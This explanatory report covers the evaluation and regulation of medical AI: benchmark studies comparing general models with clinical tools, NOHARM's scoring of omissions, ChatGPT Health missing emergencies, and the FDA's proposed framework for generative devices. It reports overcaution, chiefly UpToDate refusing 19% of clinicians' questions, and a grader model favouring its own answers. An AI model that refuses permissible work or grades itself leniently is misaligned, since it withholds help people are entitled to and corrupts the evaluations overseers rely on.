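- "Call an ambulance now" scores 10/20, or 50%.
- An answer that covers causes and medicines but not the ambulance also scores 50%.
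- An answer that recommends hospital urgently enough to earn the 10 points, but suggests driving there alone, scores 10%.

HealthBench therefore penalises harmful advice, but two answers with the same score can differ greatly in danger.

For the third stage, the team took 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had asked the hospital's private version of GPT while caring for patients. They also tested Google's AI Overview, the free summary above search results. Twelve US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer, which produced 1,800 sets of ratings.

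| System | HealthBench | Physicians' rating | Questions refused | Notes on safety-critical omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 | 1–3% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 | 1–3% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 | 1–3% | 4 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | 3.27 | 6% | 8 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 | 1–3% | 12 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 | 19% | 3 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They agreed much less about individual answers, although 89% to 95% of their scores were within one point of each other. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, scoring 2.84, and the team concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge.

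### What 100 questions can show about harm

The physicians also marked whether each answer contained harmful content or a *hallucination* (something the model had made up). The six systems did not differ significantly on either measure (P = 0.55 for harm and 0.42 for hallucinations).

That doesn't show they are equally safe. Even if a system gave no harmful answers to 100 questions, its true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. Feng and colleagues report that US physicians send OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day, so a 3% rate would mean more than 30,000 harmful answers a day.

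The published statistics suggest that the comparison had very little to work with. The test would give exactly these values if, for example, the physicians had flagged one harmful answer from each of two systems, and hallucinations on only one question. (Other counts fit too.)

The harm measure looked for harmful content, so it could miss an answer that left out something vital. When a reviewer asked for an analysis of errors, the team sorted the notes that physicians had written about low-scoring answers. The last column of the table counts the notes about safety-critical omissions. OpenEvidence had 12, and the three general models had 10 between them. UpToDate, the other clinical tool, had three. Writing a note was optional, and the team chose the categories afterwards, so these counts are only weak evidence that the systems differ.

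UpToDate's refusals make its results harder to interpret. The study left refused questions out of the ratings, so a bad answer lowered a system's average but a refusal did not. If UpToDate refused the questions it would have answered worst, answering them would have made its average even lower. But those refusals may have prevented harm, and the ratings don't count that benefit.

How much a refusal protects a patient depends on what the doctor does next. Checking a textbook or calling a specialist is probably safer than relying on a poor answer. Pasting the question into a general model bypasses the safeguard, since the general models in this study refused only 1% to 3% of questions. UpToDate would also be less useful if it refused many questions it could have answered well, and the study doesn't establish how often that happened.

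### Objections from reviewers and companies

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the study, had only the MedQA and HealthBench stages and tested older general models. A reviewer called the method circular because OpenAI had created HealthBench, its GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and its GPT-5 won. Both test sets were also public, so the questions and answers might have been in the general models' training data.

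The team responded by adding the third stage, whose questions had never been public. They also replaced GPT-4.1 with a panel of three general models from different companies, but those were the three models the study was comparing. The reviewer was still unhappy and wrote, "We are being played by the tech companies." The team agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

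Another criticism that still applies is that the researchers typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but queried the general models through an *API* (a software connection). The websites may shorten or format answers differently. The team argued that doctors have to use the websites anyway, so their effects belong in the comparison. Including them is reasonable for a hospital choosing a product, but then the study can't show whether the clinical tools have less medical knowledge.

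The companies objected more strongly. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the study and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company said it had refused the researchers access to its API, which they had wanted for a competing product. UpToDate criticised the study for using a small sample that outsiders could not reproduce and for lacking a rigorous clinical standard for correct answers. The study's senior author, Eric Oermann, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as required.

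OpenEvidence also complained that the general models might have trained on the test questions. This is a good objection to the first two stages, but it can't explain the results of the third. A conflict of interest could have affected the researchers' choice of questions, but it is less likely to have affected physicians who didn't know which system they were rating. UpToDate's objection is harder to answer, because the researchers published only sample questions from the third stage and nobody tracked patient outcomes.

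### A later study with the opposite result

Within weeks Feng and colleagues released a preprint in which OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. They used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. In each of 1,156 comparisons, a physician from a matching specialty saw two anonymous answers and chose the better one on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

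The main measure was the *win difference*, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For example, OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 on accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons, lost in 14.7% and tied in the rest, a win difference of 30.3 percentage points. Against all three general models together, its win difference was 24.7 points for accuracy and 38.8 for quality of sources.

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part. The researchers had no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, but only 149 (1.2%) completed the survey, and they may not be typical. However, OpenEvidence also won among physicians without an account, by 22.6 points for accuracy, so familiarity with its style can't fully explain the result.

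Each study took its questions from users of the kind of system that performed better. The NYU Langone clinicians had chosen to ask GPT, and the physicians in the later study had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. Doctors may already choose a tool based on the type of question. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher, told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model. If many doctors do the same, each result could be right for the kind of questions that study used.

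Neither study is good evidence about rare harms. Feng and colleagues didn't ask the physicians to judge harm, and a more accurate answer can still leave out a crucial warning.

### How NOHARM counts missing advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that counts omissions as well as harmful advice. Its 100 cases, from ten specialties, are based on real electronic messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice, with details altered to protect patients' identities. Each case also has ten variants, with changes that should not affect the right advice.

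For each case they listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, 4,249 in all. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | The doctor should do it | Leaving it out |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Neither choice |
| 1 to 3 | The doctor should not do it | Recommending it |

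The further a rating is from 5, the more serious the error. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. A severe error has a weight of 24, a moderate one 8 and a mild one 1.

The main score is a weighted F1. This combines *precision*, the share of the recommended actions that were appropriate, with *recall*, the share of the appropriate actions that the answer included:

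F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented case, a doctor should take one urgent action weighted 24, one action weighted 8 and two weighted 1 each, for a total of 34. Neither answer below recommends anything inappropriate.

| | Only the urgent action | Everything except the urgent action |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate actions included | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Precision | 100% | 100% |
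| Recall | 24/34 = 71% | 10/34 = 29% |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Without weights, the second answer would have scored much higher than the first. However, the weights don't measure how much harm patients suffer. The team chose them partly because small changes to them hardly affected the models' ranking.

### What NOHARM found

The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

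The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe errors, with no significant differences among them. As a group they also beat the four best general models on the weighted F1 score, and the irrelevant changes in the case variants affected them less. Asking for a complete answer raised the general models' scores but lowered those of the clinical tools, perhaps because the companies behind them had already tuned their instructions to the task.

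Several differences between the studies may explain why this result appears to contradict the *Nature Medicine* study. The NOHARM team ran its main tests a few months later and through APIs. It also tested some products by hand, and every product with both results scored lower by hand than through the API, though the test dates differed. Typing questions into the websites may therefore have lowered the clinical tools' scores in the earlier study. NOHARM also rewards completeness, whereas the NYU physicians rated clarity as well.

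A language model graded the answers, as in HealthBench, and such graders can be unreliable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a test in which different models barely agreed on absolute scores. In Feng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The NOHARM grader had the easier task of checking whether an answer contained an action from a list. It agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). A general model grading the answers might also have favoured other general models, but the clinical tools still did better.

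However, the grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when an answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up appointments, and a doctor who asks which drug to prescribe may already know to see the patient again. The error rates therefore measure the harm that could result if a doctor followed the answer and did nothing else, not how often patients are harmed.

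Wu and colleagues also tested whether doctors work as a safeguard. They gave 101 physicians six cases each: two to answer without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource the physician chose. Physicians did better with access to AI but still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, so a doctor who reviews an AI's answer can remove mistakes but also advice the patient needs.

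Lazarus (2026) reported in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* that Doximity Ask, a clinical tool for physicians, came first on NOHARM, ahead of OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, disputed the result and objected to AI systems getting a retest. The clinical tools did not differ significantly in severe errors, so Doximity Ask's first place is weak evidence that it is safer than OpenEvidence.

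### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

A patient who consults a chatbot at home has no doctor to review the answer. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions that can connect to medical records. On 23 February, Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published a safety evaluation of it, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls the first independent one.

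AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a test of *triage*, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each case under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses, and compared these with the urgency that three physicians had assigned.

ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies and too urgent in 65% of the non-urgent cases. It did well on cases of intermediate urgency. According to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, the tool recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but told some patients with impending respiratory failure or diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

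Sixteen versions of one case are not independent, so the result is less precise than it would be with 960 independent responses. The failure rate is still alarming, and it may be higher in practice because real users describe their symptoms less completely than clinicians do. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study in which a language model gave accurate advice on its own but did much worse when real people supplied the information.

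Medical Economics reports that ChatGPT Health sometimes identified warning signs in its explanation but still recommended waiting. Those responses would have passed an evaluation that only checked whether an answer mentioned the warning signs.

The alerts for suicidal users were also inconsistent, according to NDTV. Woebot, which used a list of crisis phrases, at least responded to the same phrase the same way every time. A general model may recognize far more ways of expressing suicidal thoughts, but its developers still have to make sure it reliably shows the helpline number.

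Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes an OpenAI news release saying that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". This may matter legally, but it doesn't help a user who asks whether to go to hospital. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Healthcare Brew that there was a real need for such tools because many people have limited access to healthcare. The study did not measure what those people would do without the chatbot, which would be a useful comparison.

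### Tests of the models from late 2026

Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (October 2026) gives some idea of how newer models handle serious cases, though it didn't include ChatGPT Health. In the test, 20 general models read summaries of 900 synthetic patients. Each model could flag one dangerous condition for the doctor. Models lost seven points for missing a serious case and one point for a false alarm.

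| Model | Serious cases missed | Benign cases flagged as serious |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

The newest models missed about as many serious cases as GPT-5.2, the version in the *Nature Medicine* study, but they raised fewer false alarms. This makes them more useful as a safeguard, because doctors may start to ignore warnings that are often wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, missed half of the serious cases, so a hospital can't assume that every general model is adequate.

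These miss rates are not comparable with ChatGPT Health's 52%. The summaries listed the relevant symptoms and stated that every other symptom on the list was absent, which real patients rarely do. Cortico also left out cases whose correct answer was unclear. In an earlier check, models gave unsafe answers almost twice as often on such cases (27.0% against 14.8%). Cortico validated its labels against a reference written by AI systems, and the company builds clinical software.

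Clinical tools have changed too. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that one of them, Darwin, correctly answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test run by OpenEvidence. Claude Fable 5 missed two, scoring 99.7%, so MedQA can no longer separate the best systems. OpenEvidence also reported that Darwin beat three general models on NOHARM, but only selected partners and researchers can use Darwin.

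The more important change for most doctors was that another new model, Osler, was to become OpenEvidence's default. The product keeps its name, but its scores from the first half of 2026, good and bad, come from the previous model. Researchers can rerun NOHARM on the new version within days because a language model does the grading, but repeating a study like Feng and colleagues' takes another hundred or more physicians.

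### Specialist layers and hospital work

A company can also build a medical safeguard around whichever general model is best at the time. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI*, attributes Doximity's result to two such additions. The software retrieves recent medical literature for each answer, and practising physicians review and correct answers, which improves later ones. This is the vendor's explanation, and NOHARM didn't test the product with and without each addition. The physicians' corrections also can't help a doctor who has already acted on the uncorrected answer.

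NOHARM directly tested one kind of layer, in which one model reviews another's advice. This reduced harmful errors when a strong model produced the final advice. Review by a different company's model helped more than self-review, probably because different models make different mistakes.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO organises the whole process of diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) describes how a general model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and the others choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the costs and check the panel's work. The panel then asks the patient a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis.

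In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. These scores measure diagnosis, and a system can name the right disease but still omit a necessary follow-up test. Because the panel's instructions are separate from the model, Microsoft can keep them when it installs a newer model.

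Hospitals also want AI for tasks other than answering questions. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang et al., 2025) reports that a fairly small model, trained on a hospital's own records and then on the task, beat much larger general models at tasks such as predicting which patients would soon return to hospital. General models can learn a lot of medicine from public text, but that text doesn't include a hospital's private records. The Nature Medicine team cites this work as an opposing view and limits its own conclusion to "particular tasks". A hospital could therefore reasonably use a general model to answer doctors' questions and keep a specialist model, with its existing validation, for predicting readmissions.

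## The FDA's plans for medical devices built on general models

If a hospital uses a general model for some tasks and a specialist model for others, US law may treat the two differently, even when both can answer the same question. The FDA regulates medical devices, and whether software counts as one depends mainly on its intended use.

### Why a chatbot can answer without review

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA infers this intent from the company's labels, advertisements and other statements. A product is not a device merely because it contains AI (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026).

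Suppose a company wants to sell an app that examines a photo of a mole and reports whether it could be melanoma. The app is a medical device, so the company would probably have to show the FDA evidence that it works before selling it. A user can also upload the photo to ChatGPT and ask the same question. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, so the FDA doesn't review the answer or require evidence that it's accurate, though ChatGPT may be more accurate than the app.

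In 2016 Congress also exempted some decision-support software for clinicians. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
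4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A tool that answers doctors' questions from published guidelines, with citations, can meet all four criteria. The mole app fails the first criterion because it analyses an image. A chatbot that advises patients fails the third.

The fourth criterion requires something like MYCIN's WHY command. With a general model, a doctor can check the cited sources but can't see why the model chose them or what it left out.

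In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on these criteria. The 2022 version generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The change suits general models, which can easily give a single answer, but a list reminds a doctor that there are alternatives. Software for time-critical decisions still falls outside the exemption, because the doctor has no time to review the basis for its recommendations.

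The agency has also widened its exemption for wellness products. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the rules for software that counts as a device have not changed. Under the January guidance, the same rules therefore apply to fewer products.

### Whether any authorised device uses generative AI

In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". A government spokesperson told it that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was "generative AI-enabled".

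UpDoc, a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, seems to contradict this. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that its maker bills it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models".

The FDA's definition of a generative device may explain the difference. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA counts a device as generative only if generative AI is integral to its output or functionality. In UpDoc, a language model holds the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model. The press report is probably right by the FDA's count, but cleared products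 may still contain language models.

UpDoc's design keeps two older safeguards. The patient's doctor chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting doses, so a clinician can read the logic in advance. If the patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention, according to the FDA's clearance documents (2025). METEO similarly passed unfamiliar sentences to a translator.

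A fixed formula can still give the wrong result if it receives the wrong number. If a patient gives a reading of 115 and the language model records 150, a correct calculation could produce too high an insulin dose. Mobileye's following-distance formula has the same weakness when the perception system supplies the wrong speed. The decision summary for UpDoc lists usability studies and software testing but no clinical study.

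Some patients can also use generative AI under the FDA's new TEMPO pilot, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### Two axes of risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that depend more heavily on generative AI. The paper followed advisory committee meetings in November 2024 and November 2025. The FDA asked for comments by 19 October and stressed that the paper was neither draft nor final guidance. The agency also left open whether it would need new legal powers.

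The FDA is considering a framework that would cover generative AI, which US bank regulators excluded from their model validation guidance in April. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, quotes the agency's principle that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

The proposed framework places each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the software acts. The least independent software gives information, such as a risk score for heart disease, without recommending anything. Software at the next level directs someone to act, for example by telling a patient to seek emergency care. Software at the level above that acts under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent software acts alone.

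The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it, from limited to severe. Advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is near the bottom, and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is near the top. Among software that acts on its own, a program that prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank lower than one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

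Several details would make it harder for a company to place its product too low:

- Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive.
- Patients usually can't check an answer, so the same output may be riskier for them than for a clinician.
- Reviewers would consider how a long conversation might develop, because a chat that starts with general information can end in advice to act.

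The law firm WSGR adds that even a measurement can be risky if the user can't check it. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to ISO 14971, an international standard for device risk that considers the probability and severity of harm. The less a person oversees the software, the more likely a wrong output is to hurt someone.

### Testing software as if it were a doctor

The FDA calls its proposed evaluation method *competency-based*. Medical schools and licensing boards examine a doctor's knowledge and then supervise the doctor in practice, rather than testing the doctor on every patient they might meet. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency thinks exhaustive testing of generative devices would be impractical too.

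The first step is *benchmarking*, which means running the device through large sets of test cases without real patients. The FDA lists ten elements to test, in four groups:

| Group | What the tests look for |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose, admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, asking the right questions, calculations such as doses, clear communication |
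| Generalisability | Consistent answers when the wording changes, and reliable performance for different groups of patients |
| Agentic skills, if the device takes actions | Safe planning, noticing errors in other software, getting human approval before irreversible steps |

The tests would penalise excessive caution as well as unsafe advice. A device that sent everyone to the emergency department would fail, as would one that refused too many questions. Counting refusals would fill a gap in the *Nature Medicine* comparison of clinical tools, which left refused questions out of its ratings.

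Companies would set their pass marks in advance. The graders would have to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. A language model could do the grading if it met the same requirement. That requirement would rule out the judges in the *Nature Medicine* study's HealthBench stage.

The second step is *clinical confirmation*, for which the FDA describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

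1. Run the device on records of real patients.
2. Let it run alongside normal care but hide its output from clinicians. (This is called *shadow deployment*.)
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. Run a study with new patients, which may be a randomised trial.

A low-risk device might need only the first or second of these, while a device that can cause severe harm would probably need more.

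The FDA also asks what to compare a device with. The standard could be a panel of qualified clinicians or a "median clinician in practice". WSGR notes a third possibility, the care patients would get without the device, which might be a long wait or nothing. That comparison could justify a device that makes more mistakes than a good doctor, if its users would otherwise see no doctor.

Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation "essentially describe verification and validation", which device makers already do. If so, the FDA is keeping its existing safeguard under new names. Lenz also objects that the paper omits an earlier step. Makers normally derive pass marks from written requirements for the device, and the FDA doesn't explain how to write those requirements for software whose output varies. An insulin calculator's requirement is easy to state, since it must return the correct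 dose every time, but for software that advises people with chest pain, someone has to decide how many missed heart attacks per thousand are acceptable.

### Monitoring after release

The FDA is considering whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual declines in performance.

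Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a premarket study covers one version of the model and one group of patients, often months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point about testing only one version is sound for products whose models change often.

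Sampling finds rare failures slowly, however. Suppose a device has a million conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000, or 100 a month. If clinicians review 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, the chance that they see even one of those failures is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

They would do better to focus on conversations in which a patient mentioned a serious symptom and the device didn't recommend urgent care. Software could find these conversations. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help with monitoring, and how those agents would be evaluated.

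Lenz doubts that the agency will go through with the trade. An earlier FDA guidance document also allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience the device centre has been reluctant to rely on such data.

### The finished device and the supplier's model

Many companies will build their devices on a general model from OpenAI, Google or another supplier. The FDA would evaluate the finished device as users get it, "not the foundation model standing alone" (*foundation model* is the agency's term for the general model). A high score for Gemini on medical exam questions would therefore not be enough for a device built on Gemini.

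The device maker still needs to know something about the model, and its supplier may not want to share trade secrets. The FDA suggests a voluntary *master file*, which would work like this:

1. The model's developer sends confidential information directly to the FDA.
2. The developer gives a device maker permission to refer to the file.
3. The device maker cites the file in its own application.
4. FDA reviewers read the file together with the maker's evidence about the finished device.

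The file could describe the model's design, where its training data came from, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of patients and built-in guardrails. It could also include a promise to give notice of updates. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to a system for drugs that lets the manufacturer of a gel capsule tell the FDA what is in it without telling the drug company.

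A file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), and device makers would still have to prove that their own products are safe and effective. A file would solve only part of the problem that banks have with secretive suppliers, because the regulator could see the confidential details but the device maker's own engineers might not. The promise of notice may be the most useful part, since NEDA says it got no notice of Tessa's upgrade.

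The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer that earns most of its money elsewhere may see little reason to prepare a file for a few device makers. Innolitics suggests that a file could help a developer win healthcare customers, which is plausible if device makers have several good models to choose from.

### An example: a symptom-triage assistant

A hypothetical assistant is built on a supplier's general model. Adults describe their symptoms, and it tells them to call an ambulance, see a doctor soon or stay at home. The exemption for clinicians' software doesn't cover it, because its maker declares this purpose and the advice goes to patients.

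Its position on the two axes depends on what it does with the answer:

| Version | How independently it acts | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what can cause chest pain | Gives information | Moderate to severe, if users rely on it to rule out an emergency |
| Tells the patient how urgently to seek care | Directs action | Severe |
| Does the same, but only for mild skin rashes | Directs action | Mostly limited |
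| Calls an ambulance by itself | Acts alone | Severe |

The maker sells the second version. It tests the assistant on 600 simulated emergencies, then in a study with 300 real ones, and the assistant misses none. By the rule of three, the miss rate is below about 0.5% on the simulated cases and 1% in the study. The maker has also added a fixed rule outside the model that recommends an ambulance whenever a user reports both chest pain and trouble breathing.

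Then the supplier updates its model. The FDA has not published a list of what to retest, but its proposed approach suggests something like this:

| Safeguard or evidence | After the update |
|---|---|
| Intended use and position on the axes | Kept, unless the device can now do more |
| Test cases and pass marks | Kept, unless the new model may have trained on the cases |
| Results on the 600 simulated emergencies | Run again |
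| Sessions with actors | Repeat at least some |
| Study of 300 real emergencies | Evidence about the old version, and the maker must justify not repeating it |
| Fixed rule for chest pain and trouble breathing | Kept, after checking that it still receives the symptoms |
| Monitoring | Kept, with closer review at first |

The maker can rerun the simulated emergencies quickly if software plays the patients. It can't replay old conversations, because the new model may ask questions that the recorded patients never answered. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made the same point about testing a car's planner on recordings. The real emergencies took months to collect, so for a while the maker would have new benchmark results but no clinical study of the version patients are using.

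Under current rules, a maker needs a new submission if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can avoid this with a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the FDA approves certain future changes in advance, together with the tests they must pass. UpDoc's plan covers six kinds of change, including new insulin products and more languages, and each must leave the dosing logic fixed and pass all the software tests. Replacing the language model is not one of the six, so UpDoc would have to judge whether that change was significant enough to need a new submission.

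The triage assistant would be harder to cover with a plan like UpDoc's. The supplier's model, rather than a fixed algorithm, decides how urgent a case is, so an update changes the part that gives the medical advice. The maker could agree on benchmarks and pass marks with the FDA in advance, but it doesn't control when the supplier changes the model or by how much. The maker could pay to stay on the old version while it tests the new one. Innolitics recommends negotiating for this in the contract, and in 2024 it proposed nightly tests to detect unannounced changes.

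### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and commenters disagreed widely. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers and model developers among others, generally supported the two axes. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies might place similar devices at different points on the grid. The Chamber also warned that if the burden of proof rises sharply at a line on the grid, companies will design products to stay just below it.

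The Chamber objected to general "competency" as a standard. It preferred testing a device on the specific tasks in its intended use, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when someone needs urgent care. If a device passes a competency test, people might think it has a doctor's general abilities.

The two positions are closer than they sound, since the FDA would also choose its tests to fit each device's intended use and risk. They could differ on requests outside the intended tasks. A triage assistant may get a message about suicide or a request to change an insulin dose, and a test limited to triage could miss a dangerous reply. The FDA's test of whether a device stays within its purpose would cover such cases. Specific tasks are still a better basis for pass marks, because "misses no more than 1 in 200 heart attacks" is easier to check than "is competent in emergencies".

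The Chamber also asked the FDA not to presume that patient-facing software is riskier. It pointed out that information for a patient to discuss at a future appointment is much less dangerous than advice to change a medicine immediately. That is a fair distinction, but a patient may act on the information before the appointment.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, since the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Providers have an obvious interest in limiting their own liability, but they are right that a doctor can't rerun thousands of test cases after an update. However, a hospital can check whether the device suits its own patients and staff, which the maker may not be able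 to do. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but "that's not always happening". Owens also wanted hospitals to vet the tools themselves.

The "developers" held responsible could also be either the device maker or the supplier of the general model. The FDA would put the burden of proof on the device maker. If an update by the supplier caused the triage assistant to miss heart attacks, the device maker would have to detect the problem.

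### What remains undecided

The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence it would want for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of medical device, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). Covington also notes that the FDA hasn't proposed separate rules for AI agents that plan and carry out several steps by themselves.

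Formal guidance could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, but important guidance followed only years later. In the meantime, it made policy through individual decisions. For example, it accepted its first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them. The first approvals of generative devices may set precedents in the same way.

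The most important open question is which functions count as devices. The FDA acknowledges that some or all of the generative tools now used in healthcare may fall outside its device rules, but it doesn't specify which. The Chamber wants the agency to decide whether each function is a device before applying the risk grid. Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

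Until the FDA draws that line, a company that declares its triage assistant a medical device has to do all of this testing, while a general chatbot can give the same advice without any of it. Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that many companies are sticking to administrative tools until the FDA clarifies what it needs.

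## Whether safety belongs to the model, the system or the use

The FDA proposes to judge the finished device instead of the general model inside it, but people who work on AI safety disagree about where protection belongs. Some want most of it in the system around the model. Others want AI companies to meet thresholds like those engineers set for reactors and aircraft. Many developers rely on the safety training that general models already receive. If that training is enough, a hospital that switches to a general model can drop much of its own safety work.

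### What a model can't know about a request

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that it is usually impossible to tell whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people use it. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a malicious link. The text may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, its developer would therefore have to make it refuse to write any emails.

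Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which gives it far more evidence than a model gets from a single request.

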